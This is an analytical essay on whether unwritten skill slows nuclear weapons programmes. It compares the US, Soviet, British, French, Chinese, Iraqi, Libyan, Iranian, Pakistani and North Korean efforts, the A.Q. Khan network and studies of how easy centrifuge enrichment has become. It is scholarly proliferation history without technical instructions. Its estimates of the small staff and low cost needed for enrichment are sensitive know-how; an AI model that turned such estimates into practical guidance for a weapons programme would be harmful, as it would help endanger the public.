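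Some episodes involved personal skill. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling very small samples. Its theorists struggled with an unfamiliar branch of physics until Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience in it, explained the simple intuitions their mathematics lacked. Dennis adds that almost every technically minded man in America between the wars had built and repaired radios as a hobby, so many of the physicists already knew how to solder and find faults. All these skills came from outside weapons work, so they can survive or disappear whatever happens to weapons programmes. For example, few physicists now grow up repairing radios.

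### Livermore had the files

Livermore had easier access to a predecessor's documents than any other new team has had. When it opened in September 1952, staff with the right clearances could read what Los Alamos had written down, and Los Alamos also gave it some technical help. But very few of the newcomers had ever designed a nuclear weapon. The core staff were about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, around half of them physicists with recent doctorates. They could not easily learn by working alongside Los Alamos staff, who resented Teller's criticism of them and felt they had not received due credit for the first hydrogen bomb.

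Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. A hydrogen bomb test a year later released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

Dennis regards this as an excellent example of how hard it is for well-trained people to make a weapon even when they have all the classified information. But as he acknowledges, Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its first devices were attempts at something new, and experienced designers might have failed too. The episode shows that having the files on one design does not make newcomers good at another. Livermore's designers never tried to build a Los Alamos bomb from the Los Alamos files, so we don't know whether they could have.

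### Two copies of the same bomb

The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki, and both learned a great deal about it from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany. Fuchs joined the British mission to Los Alamos and worked on central parts of the bomb while passing information to Soviet intelligence. Dennis points out that the British could afterwards consult Fuchs in person, while the Soviet team had only his documents.

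In the second half of 1945 Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues received a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb. They were already working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one. Nobody on the team had worked on the Manhattan Project. Although Stalin gave the work enormous priority, they took four years to reach a test, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the weapon. When Khariton requested 70 people for the first design centre, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. The scientists had little experience of mass production, so in 1948 the government brought in a senior mechanical engineer to take charge of it.

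Khariton later said that the material from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that Soviet scientists and engineers had to do all the same calculations and experiments. His statement is among the most direct support for the idea of reinvention, but it should be treated with some caution. Soviet veterans had an interest in showing that they had not merely stolen the bomb. A team working from stolen papers would also have wanted to check them in case they were mistaken or planted, and checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A large part of the four years went into creating a nuclear industry, which the Soviet Union would have needed however good its drawings were.

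The finished weapon was very close to the original, and its makers called the differences minor. On this evidence, a strong team with full state backing could make a fairly faithful copy from documents, but not quickly or with a small staff.

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, spread widely through its divisions. An American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and the British mission had left its written records behind, so its former members wrote a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying had left him with an outstanding memory of the work and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers with him. The hope was that Britain could duplicate the bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work".

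That hope was mostly disappointed. The project began in 1947 and tested its first weapon in October 1952. Planners in 1944 had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The Los Alamos veterans could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but each had seen only some of the work, and there were several parts that none of them knew how to make. In the last year the team was still solving serious problems at the last minute.

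Britain did not end up with a copy of the American bomb either. William Penney, who led the weapons project, reluctantly altered the design in 1950, and his team altered it again in 1951. The first change arose from a decision about safety. The British did not want an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon on board, as the Americans had done, but then worried about an accident while the crew finished assembling it in flight. MacKenzie and Spinardi take the changes as a sign that the British could not duplicate the American bomb, but a change made to meet different safety requirements does not necessarily show a lack of skill.

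The British and Soviet cases fit poorly with a simple version of the tacit-knowledge argument. The Soviet Union, with only documents to work from, took four years to build a bomb, a year less than Britain took with experienced people. The British project had fewer resources for producing fissile material, and other parts of the government resisted releasing skilled staff to it, so its slower pace does not prove that experience was useless. The comparison does suggest that priority and money can matter more than personal contact.

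### France and China without a design to copy

MacKenzie and Spinardi found no evidence that France copied anyone. Some French scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but they helped produce fissile material and did not design weapons. Many people in France opposed a bomb, and others thought only a superpower could build one until the British test weakened that belief. The government committed itself to building a bomb in 1954, set up two research centres in 1955 and tested a weapon in February 1960. In 1957 the project employed more than 750 people, not counting those producing plutonium, and this number tripled in two years.

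France took about as long as Britain to build a bomb, even though it lacked the manual and the veterans of weapons design that Britain had. The dates fit two explanations. The manual and veterans may have helped Britain less than the British had hoped, or France may have had an easier task because it started eight years later, when more of the relevant science was public.

In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb to copy, but it never delivered one. It did supply a reactor and plant designs, and gave thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers general training. It also sent two weapons designers, whom the Chinese remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When Soviet advisers withdrew in 1960, these two left behind some shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and use. China tested its first bomb in 1964, after about nine years of work by several hundred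 thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium.

The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for these five countries. "Contact" means significant personal contact with a design team that had already succeeded.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years | Contact | Tried to copy | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
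| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it | 1967 |

A team with a "no" in the contact column may still have learned from more than print. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreign scientists and engineers for important work. Instead, in almost every case from Britain, France and China onwards, they sent some of their own people to foreign nuclear laboratories in the early years and then brought them home to teach others. Much of this training was officially for peaceful purposes. It provided practical experience in related fields, though it could not turn anyone into a weapons designer.

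### What the dates cannot show

Every one of these countries had to produce fissile material while it was learning to design a weapon, so nobody can tell how much sooner the Soviet or British designers would have finished if they had been given plutonium in the first year. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this rules out any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon". Livermore did not have this problem, because it could draw on the American stock of fissile material. It would be the best case for measuring know-how alone if it had not chosen to experiment with new designs.

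The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also limited evidence of what the documents were worth. The United States had the world's largest economy and was fighting a world war, so a poorer country that took four or five years may have been doing rather well. Measuring the documents' value would require comparing the Soviet programme with the same programme without Fuchs, and no such case exists. The documents could have saved the Soviets a year, or several, even though their programme took longer than the American one.

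Large staffs and long schedules may also reflect caution. The plutonium for the first American bombs cost about a billion dollars in 1940s money, so it made sense to spend heavily on a design that would work the first time. No well-documented programme has settled for a single crude weapon, so the historical record doesn't show how few people that would take.

The record of first tests is harder to reconcile with a strong view of tacit knowledge. Dennis expects a programme without such knowledge to cost more, take longer and fail more often in its early stages. The dates are consistent with programmes taking longer, but the first tests of the early programmes outside the United States all seem to have worked. Rumours circulated of a failed Indian test before the successful one in 1974, but an informed source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the rumours were false. They concede that the successful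 first tests count against the idea that weapons skill is strictly local.

These teams had spent years on non-nuclear experiments before their first nuclear tests, so they may well have learned the skill by trial and error rather than from documents. But they learned it without exploding a nuclear weapon of their own, so a basic bomb evidently depends less on nuclear tests than the American designers' refined warheads did.

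North Korea is the clearest later exception. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies believed that it already had one or two bombs. According to the political scientist Jacques Hymans's *Botching the Bomb* (2012), they had estimated its stock of plutonium and presumed that turning plutonium into a weapon was easy. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, "essentially fizzled", and the second, in 2009, did not work properly either. The 2006 test suggests that the agencies were wrong by a decade or more. The North Koreans may have lacked skill, or they may have attempted an ambitious design, as Livermore did, and the weak explosion alone is not enough to tell which. Whatever was missing in 2006 delayed them but did not stop them. They kept trying, and their sixth test, in 2017, was far more powerful than any of the earlier ones.

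The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, and only France, with eight, was slower. If each new step required a great deal of unwritten skill, the followers should have struggled more. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less for the hydrogen stage, which agrees with their interviewees' greater confidence in calculating it. The followers may also have been faster because they knew a hydrogen bomb was feasible, whereas doubts about this had held the Americans back. Each follower also already had an experienced team from its atomic bomb, which a state starting again after a long hiatus would not have.

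### Mismanagement as a rival explanation

Hymans attributes slow and failed programmes to how governments treat their scientists. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) he counts seventeen states that made a firm decision at the highest level to build the bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), in about seventeen years on average. Six had failed, and the outcome in Iran was still open.

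This pattern is strange if the main obstacle is technical, because published science and equipment for sale both increased over the period, which should have made later programmes quicker. Money doesn't explain it either. Hymans calculates that average income per head at the start, in 1990 international dollars, was $3,773 in the states that got the bomb and $5,520 in those that failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, closed off the easiest routes, but its inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, some twenty years after the slowdown began.

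*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) develops his own theory, which starts from the idea that a weapons project needs many highly educated people to cooperate, think for themselves and care about the result. Where a state has a professional civil service, its officials can usually keep politicians out of technical decisions. Where a ruler governs through personal loyalty, which political scientists call neopatrimonial rule, little prevents him from setting impossible deadlines, promoting flatterers or jailing experts who object. The more such a ruler wants the bomb, the more he interferes and the worse the work goes. Unlike most later projects, most of the early ones were in developed countries with professional bureaucracies.

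China under Mao looks like a counterexample, since it was poor and in turmoil but still tested a bomb three years ahead of its original target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, valued expertise above political reliability and liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant". China's nuclear submarine project, by contrast, faltered during the Cultural Revolution, when the authorities sent leading scientists to work on farms.

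The same theory implies that contact with skilled people is of little use to a government that cannot manage them. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to leading laboratories in Europe and North America, as Carrigan's successful states did, but thousands of its scientists and engineers then left for careers in the West. A government that has no good scientists of its own to consult, or ignores them, also has trouble telling an expert from a fraud. Argentina recruited at least 184 scientists and engineers from Germany after the war. President Perón put one recruit, the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter, in charge of a secret nuclear laboratory, and in 1951 announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Richter had misread his experiment and had no peer-reviewed publications.

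*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects three reviews of the book and Hymans's reply. All three reviewers admired the book, but two found cases that fit its theory badly. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union under Stalin had the kind of personal rule that, according to Hymans, should ruin a project, yet it ran the second fastest programme in history. The United States had the fastest, although it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Fuhrmann thought the urgency of the war explained American speed more naturally. Hymans replied that institutions are "not destiny", that exceptional managers can overcome them, and that the index is crude. Allowing for exceptional managers makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a gifted manager can explain any success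 under poor institutions.

The other critic, Gaurav Kampani, argued that Hymans had overlooked Iraq's shortage of skilled technical people, which is close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi would say. Some cases could also be classified differently. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) thinks that Iraq, one of the six failures, would most likely have had the bomb by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Fuhrmann suggests that Brazil's need for a bomb declined as its security improved, in which case Brazil may have lost interest more than it failed. There have been only ten programmes since 1970, so reclassifying one or two would noticeably change the success rate, but the contrast with seven successes out of seven would still be large.

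### How to tell the two explanations apart

The two explanations overlap, because bad management also makes it harder for a programme to build up skill. Frightened engineers hide their mistakes, and experts who have been arrested cannot train others. Hymans himself calls the communities of weapons researchers the real keepers of the nuclear flame, and approvingly cites MacKenzie and Spinardi for the idea that the bomb might disappear through neglect.

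Still, the theories lead to different expectations. If management matters most, a well-run newcomer with good documents should build a bomb quickly, and interference should wreck a project even when its staff are experienced. If tacit knowledge is the main difficulty, even a well-run newcomer should have to repeat much of its predecessor's work, and experienced colleagues should save it time.

British scientists worked in a state with strong professional institutions, but they still had to relearn many practical tasks that their own manual was meant to cover. Political meddling cannot easily explain that. The slowdown after 1970 is hard to attribute to tacit knowledge, because the skill required for a basic bomb did not increase and more of it became available in machines and in the civil nuclear industry. Most plausibly, tacit knowledge helps to explain why even a good programme needs several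 years and hundreds of specialists, and mismanagement explains much of why other programmes took decades and sometimes produced no bomb.

Comparisons that hold one factor constant would provide better evidence. Kampani proposed comparing different technologies within one country. Iraq, for example, built missiles and chemical weapons under the same ruler who failed to get a nuclear bomb, which suggests that misrule alone was not the obstacle. Historians could also compare a single programme before and after a change of manager, when most of the staff stayed the same. Where archives are open, they could examine what delayed each stage. An order from above that made months of work useless would support Hymans, while a problem that baffled a competent, undisturbed team until somebody with experience arrived would support MacKenzie and Spinardi.

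Statistical tests by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, which Hymans cites in his reply to the reviewers, support Hymans's view that the value of foreign help depends on how well the recipient manages its programme. But there are too few nuclear programmes for statistical tests to separate many causes at once.

Which explanation is right matters for uninvention. Several of the states best placed to rebuild nuclear weapons after a long hiatus, such as the United States, Britain and France, have the kind of institutions that Hymans associates with fast programmes. If he is right, the seventeen-year average since 1970 is a poor guide to how long they would need. The three to five years that each of them took the first time, including the production of fissile material, is a better guide.

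## Buying designs and machines: Iraq and the A.Q. Khan network

Several governments that wanted the bomb after 1970 could buy things that earlier programmes had to make or work out themselves. By the 1980s textbooks, fast computers and precision machinery were for sale, and from the late 1980s a smuggling network run from Pakistan sold enrichment technology and weapon designs. If purchases like these could replace skill, even a very long hiatus would hardly delay a government with money to spend.

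### Iraq before 1991

MacKenzie and Spinardi treat Iraq's programme as a natural experiment on this question. It seems to have started in the mid-1970s and had high priority, plenty of money and computing power, and a fairly large pool of scientists and engineers. Its staff searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs useful for weapons work. Foreign authorities intercepted some orders, but companies in seven industrial countries sold Iraq much of the equipment it wanted.

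After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors examined Iraq's programme in unusual detail. The Iraqis had produced at least five bomb designs without settling on a practical one. An American weapons designer who assessed them called them all primitive, although each was better than the last. Western experts thought the design the Iraqis were working towards was dangerous. The Iraqis seem to have accepted the danger because they doubted they could make a safer version work.

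MacKenzie and Spinardi cite an assessment that a shortage of skilled people slowed both enrichment and weapon design in Iraq. Iraqi staff had very little contact with anyone who had built a bomb, so they had to develop much of the technology themselves and repeat a good deal of experimental work, even where they had foreign documents and equipment.

But much of Iraq's delay came from the difficulty of producing fissile material, so it is little evidence of how hard a bomb is to design. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that may have been the programme's intended source of plutonium, which left the Iraqis with the harder task of enriching uranium. Dennis points out that they then relied on a slow method from the Manhattan Project. He thinks Western intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq because they assumed it would build on other states' progress, when it was repeating the Manhattan Project.

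Management was the other problem. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, used archives and fieldwork to reconstruct how the Iraqi and Libyan programmes looked to the scientists and managers inside them. Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) that Saddam Hussein's competing agencies spent days in meetings blaming each other for delays. In 1985 the leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 but did not say what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. They eventually blamed an agency run by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of them.

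Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere in the late 1980s. The programme was beginning to make progress when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. This is some evidence against the view that purchases achieve little without experienced people, because Iraq still had few of them when its work began to speed up. Braut-Hegghammer's estimate that Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s implies that the programme would have taken about twenty years. No one can test this forecast, and people inside the programme were poor forecasters. In autumn 1990 Kamil told Saddam that they were on the threshold of a bomb, which was untrue.

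Iraq's purchases clearly did not enable it to build a bomb quickly. Because of the war, it is not known whether they would have enabled it to build one eventually.

### What Khan took from the Netherlands

Enrichment raises the share of one form of uranium from its natural level of less than one per cent to the level needed for a reactor or a bomb. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. The modern centrifuge reached Western Europe largely through the engineer Gernot Zippe, who had worked on it in the Soviet Union after the war. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Zippe left in 1956 and realised at a conference the following year how advanced the Soviet team's designs were. He then carried on the work in West Germany.

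Some analysts cited by the magazine believe that German scientists' work on centrifuges and other nuclear projects advanced the Soviet weapons effort by as much as five to ten years. That is hard to reconcile with a first bomb test only four years after the Soviet programme began. Still, Zippe's career shows how a technology can move with a person who has worked on it. Documents have some value too, since Iraqi centrifuge engineers later benefited from a report Zippe published in 1960, as Carrigan notes.

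Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He learned about centrifuges in the Dutch programme and stole information about them for Pakistan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). Montgomery, the political scientist whose statistical work Hymans cites, mostly rejects the usual view that Khan gave Pakistan a short cut to the bomb and then sold it to others.

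Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the stolen plans were of limited use. They were incomplete and partly wrong, and they described a machine that Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, had abandoned before Khan stole them. They also omitted the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and tolerances. Engineers who know those reasons can tell what they can safely change when they cannot get the right material or make a part accurately enough. Without them, engineers have to copy everything or experiment, like the British laser builders who struggled to machine a part that others had filed roughly to shape.

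Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge and had to change its whole approach to enrichment to use Khan's plans. Montgomery quotes an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design. Countries that developed a simpler machine by themselves took two years on average. So Pakistan may have lost time by stealing the plans.

The figures do not prove this, because the two kinds of centrifuge were not equally hard to build. Pakistan also had less industry than some of the other countries and could not make many of the parts, so Khan built a network of foreign suppliers. Rivalry between the plutonium and uranium teams added to the difficulties, and hardly anyone supervised Khan. But Pakistan still needed years of development even though Khan had worked as an engineer in the Dutch programme, so his own knowledge must have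 been incomplete too.

### A proven bomb design from China

According to news reports, China also gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. American officials said China had successfully tested a weapon of this design in 1966. But one official remarked that having a cookbook does not mean you can bake the cake at the first attempt, and MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a report that Pakistan needed several years to master the technology.

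Dennis thinks the gift had little effect on how fast Pakistan got its bomb, because its engineers still had to reinvent the tacit knowledge behind the Chinese weapon. If so, Pakistan is stronger evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than the Soviet copy of the American bomb. Pakistan reportedly had both a proven design and the material for two weapons, while Stalin's engineers had to wait for plutonium whatever they knew about design.

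The comparison is not decisive, because it is unclear from the reports whether Pakistan tried to turn the Chinese uranium into bombs as soon as it arrived. A government with only enough material for two weapons might prefer to keep it in reserve while its engineers practised. Everything known about the transfer comes from officials, journalists and Khan himself, who all had reasons to shape the story. Several years is also not very long. If Pakistan would otherwise have needed ten years to develop its own design, the Chinese documents were valuable, even though its engineers still had to learn the work.

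### Three customers

From 1987 to 2002, Khan helped distribute nuclear material and technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to the Belfer Center's *Exporting the Bomb*. The business had grown out of Pakistan's own purchasing network. In a thesis summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, Christopher Clary called Khan's network the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever. He wrote that, for the first time, suppliers, material, enrichment technology and warhead designs were all outside any state's control.

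Clary was describing what was for sale, but the customers got very different results from it.

Libya had sought the bomb since 1970. In the 1970s it tried and failed to buy finished weapons from other states, and in the 1980s its scientists worked on centrifuges with, in Braut-Hegghammer's words, "zero results". Khan then offered Libya a nearly complete production system. By 2003 it had many of the parts, as well as drawings of a Chinese warhead, but it had produced almost nothing with them when it agreed that year to give up the programme.

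*A Case Study of Illicit Transfer* describes how a Swiss family gave the Libyan programme training as well as technical data. This complicates Montgomery's statement that the network's technology arrived without tacit knowledge. However, the family itself depended heavily on technical assistance from the Khan network, so the Libyans were learning at third hand.

Iran obtained the same kind of centrifuge as Libya and had all the materials to make more, but many of the machines broke apart during operation. Gholam-Reza Aqazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in 2006 that they had "turned to powder". According to Carrigan, the engineers did not know why at first. They eventually traced the failures to a seemingly trivial workshop habit. In April 2006 Iran announced that it had enriched uranium, and by the early 2020s it was enriching it far beyond what power stations need.

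North Korea already had a plutonium industry, much of which it had built itself. It chose a better centrifuge than the one Iran and Libya had started with, and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium. Montgomery therefore concludes that Khan's network did not materially speed up the first North Korean bomb, although it probably let the country build a larger arsenal.

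| Buyer | What it obtained | People and institutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Equipment, published research, computer programs | Many scientists but few with relevant experience; feuding agencies | No bomb by 1991, when war ended the programme |
| Pakistan | Stolen centrifuge plans and foreign parts; reportedly a proven bomb design and some enriched uranium | Trained scientists, limited industry, rival teams | Six years to complete a centrifuge design; eventually a nuclear arsenal |
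| Libya | Centrifuge plans and parts, warhead drawings, some training | Very few scientists; very weak state institutions | Almost nothing working by 2003 |
| Iran | Centrifuge plans and parts | Good universities; many scientists trained abroad | Early failures, then large-scale enrichment |
| North Korea | A better centrifuge design | An existing nuclear industry | Centrifuges made at home, after a first test with plutonium |

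### Why Iran succeeded where Libya failed

Iran and Libya are useful to compare because they bought similar goods from the Khan network. Khan later complained that both countries had lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how for the work. He was right about Libya, but Iran acquired all three.

The most obvious difference between Iran and Libya was the number of capable engineers. Carrigan writes that Iran had a good educational system and a growing scientific community. Iran sent many scientists and engineers abroad, mostly to Russia but also to Pakistan. As recently as 2003, Russians had trained hundreds of Iranians at reactor sites. Libya could not educate enough scientists, so it hired foreigners, many of them Egyptian. During Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt, some of the Egyptians went on strike and apparently won better conditions.

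South Africa, which built nuclear bombs and later dismantled them in the early 1990s, had developed its nuclear staff much as Iran later did. In the 1950s it had scientists who understood the theory but did not know how to run a nuclear programme. It sent people to laboratories in Europe and the United States, where a few worked beside veterans of the Manhattan Project. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Most of this training concerned peaceful technology, so South Africa still had to work out how to build the weapons. Its scientists returned with practical nuclear experience that they could pass on to colleagues, whereas Libya lost knowledge whenever its foreign staff went home.

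Libya also lacked people with ordinary technical skills. Braut-Hegghammer reports that scientists often did not turn up for work, that nobody could repair broken telephones and photocopiers, and that staff left some expensive equipment in its packaging, fearing that the unreliable electricity supply would damage it. Sand clogged the pipes of a Soviet-supplied research reactor. The Washington Institute concluded that a lack of nuclear expertise had severely hampered Libya's main research centre.

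Libya's weak institutions are part of the explanation. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state in the 1970s, leaving few people able to plan a complicated project or check its progress. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer describes the nuclear programme as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another. Yet Gaddafi's son and the head of the programme both told her that in 2003 it had been five years from the nuclear threshold, which she considers clearly unrealistic. If the leadership believed this estimate, it would not have known what help the programme still needed.

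Iran also had more time. Nineteen years passed between the network's earliest transfers and the 2006 announcement. Libya received most of its shipments much later, and American and British intelligence officers knew about them by 2000. Libya may also have wanted the bomb less. Montgomery suggests that it may have used the programme partly as a bargaining chip. A late start and weak commitment may explain part of Libya's failure, but after its thirty years of earlier attempts, it is hard to believe that a few more years would have changed much.

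The knowledge Iran needed to avoid the habit that destroyed its centrifuges was relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. Someone who had built the machines could have explained it in a sentence, but probably nobody thought to. The designers' unrecorded reasons in Montgomery's example may belong in the same category, at least where the designers still remembered them, and a fuller manual could have included both.

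But a fuller manual would not have saved Iran much time on this fault. Carrigan thinks the Iranians probably lost some machines and a few weeks to finding it, out of nineteen years. Much more of the delay seems to have come from the poor design Iran had bought, its slowness in making its own parts, weak management and foreign pressure. Unless similar faults occurred often, the best-known example of tacit knowledge in Iran's programme explains only a small part of its slow progress.

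Even an excellent manual would have been of limited use in Libya without reliable electricity, people who could repair equipment and managers who checked that work was continuing. Dennis compares the Libyan case to Gaddafi's purchases of sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in the armed forces could operate. He adds that even with a complete nuclear plant, Libya would have depended on its supplier for all the skills needed to assemble a weapon.

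By 2011 Iran also seemed to be trying to buy skill. Dennis, who says he relied on public reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency and had no access to classified material, writes that Iran had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach a specialised part of the work. If the reports were accurate, Iran had evidently decided that published information was not enough, or at least that a teacher would save time.

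### Whether foreign help speeds things up

Anyone describing a single case can choose which facts to stress, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across many programmes, but they disagree about what they have found.

Montgomery argued in 2005, in *Ringing In Proliferation*, that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not been able to cut their development times significantly, and that they lacked tacit knowledge. He based this on a technical review of each country's progress. All three depended on Pakistan, at the centre of the network, for both technology and advice. He therefore recommended putting pressure on Pakistan, since its customers could do little to help each other.

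His later essay explains the poor results by dividing the spread of a technology into four stages. A country first gets access to it, then puts it into use, then fits it into the rest of its programme. Finally, other countries respond with measures such as export controls or arms agreements. Buying plans and parts completes only the first stage. A machine designed for one country's factories may be hard to make in another's, and the more complicated the machine, the harder it is to tell why it has failed.

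Montgomery even calls the spread of Khan's centrifuges a success for non-proliferation, but the buyers' lack of tacit knowledge was only one cause of their delays. All the customers used similar parts, so intelligence agencies could follow the shipments, and what they learned about the machines also helped with the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant. A buyer with better-hidden suppliers would have avoided some of these delays without gaining any skill. Montgomery's claim also looks weaker now than when Iran's programme was small, because Iran eventually used the technology to build an extensive enrichment industry.

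In the essay, Montgomery extends the argument to 3D printing and artificial intelligence. Files for 3D printing are easy to copy, but he notes that using them still requires expensive machinery and a lot of tacit knowledge. He expects artificial intelligence to have little net effect, since it might help engineers develop parts faster and also help analysts find secret plants. He considers it mainly as a tool for such tasks and says little about a system that could answer an engineer's questions at length.

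The American political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion about foreign help in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He counted at least fourteen cases between 1958 and 2002 of what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, which covers help with designing and building weapons, gifts of weapons-grade material, and help with building plants to produce it. Using statistical tests, he found that states receiving such assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were states with more industry.

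Kroenig's data group very different kinds of help into one category. For instance, France helped Israel build a plutonium plant between 1959 and 1965 and let Israeli scientists observe a French nuclear test, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The plant helped with material, while the visit put the scientists in contact with people who had already built a bomb. China reportedly gave Pakistan fissile material, documents and help with enrichment. So even if assistance helps states get the bomb, we cannot tell from the statistics whether documents alone would have worked.

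It is also unclear whether the assistance caused the success. Governments may choose to help states that might have succeeded anyway. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler tested this in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*. Kroenig's result disappeared when they added broader measures of state capacity, including a standard index of national power. Their finding fits the contrast between Iran and Libya, two dissimilar states that received similar goods. But fourteen transfers are very few for such a test, particularly when stronger states may also be more attractive partners, and a weak statistical result does not show that help was useless to every recipient.

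### Kemp's case that enrichment has become easy

Kemp, whose figures Montgomery uses, poses the most serious challenge to the importance of tacit knowledge. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he described a study of 21 centrifuge programmes that drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and examined what building a centrifuge requires. He concluded that technology had once been a real barrier but had slowly stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s.

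*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could now develop a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help. Formerly secret studies by the American and British governments had also suggested this. A passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) compares the needs of a centrifuge programme with those of the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak. Kemp thought a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million in 2014.

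Part of this supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. If countries developing their own simple machines took two years on average, and Pakistan took six with stolen plans, then plans are a poor substitute for the understanding that the successful engineers gained by building and testing machines themselves. Both Kemp and Montgomery therefore give a would-be nuclear state reason to distrust shortcuts.

Kemp's figures weaken the case that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. In his account, building centrifuges does take tacit skill, but competent engineers can acquire it fairly quickly without a teacher who has built one. If a generation of centrifuge builders retired without successors, a later generation could probably replace the lost skill in a few years. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that having to relearn such skills would slow rearmament, but for this part of the task the delay would be slight.

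This may not hold for the whole bomb. Engineers can build a centrifuge, learn from its failure and build another at modest cost. They can't practise like this with complete nuclear weapons, although they can test many parts separately. The countries Kemp studied also had engineers with experience of other machinery, and some, such as Italy and Sweden, already had strong industries. His evidence also concerns only fissile material, so a country that found enrichment easy would still have to design a weapon.

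Kemp himself says one hard part remains, which is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He says Libya's political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions held it back, and possibly Iraq's did too. Braut-Hegghammer and Hymans reached similar conclusions by other methods. Knowing how to manage research could also be called tacit knowledge, since people learn it largely by doing it, but it isn't specific to nuclear weapons. Any country with a working aircraft or electronics industry would retain it through a hiatus in nuclear weapons work.

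Because governments can no longer rely on technology controls, Kemp wants them to reduce states' reasons for seeking the bomb, by easing threats to their security and making nuclear weapons less prestigious. MacKenzie and Spinardi reached much the same political conclusion, though they were far less optimistic about how quickly engineers can learn.

### A "show slower"

In his 2013 article, Dennis concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a nuclear weapons programme but does not stop it. He thought the delay could give diplomats and others time to act. A country that has resources, time and a civil nuclear power programme, and makes the bomb a priority, will be hard to stop.

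Pakistan and North Korea fit this judgement well, since both had setbacks but eventually got the bomb. Iran fits it on enrichment, since its engineers lost machines and years to a bad design but learned to build better machines. None of the three cases shows precisely how much of the delay came from missing skill, and Pakistan's six years may have had as much to do with choosing the wrong centrifuge.

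Libya looks like a counterexample, because more than thirty years of effort produced nothing close to a weapon. Dennis could fairly reply that Libya never met his conditions, since it had money but few trained people, no nuclear power industry and doubtful commitment. But that reply narrows his claim considerably. A state without the engineers and institutions to learn from its mistakes may never acquire the missing knowledge, even when the seller delivers everything it offers.

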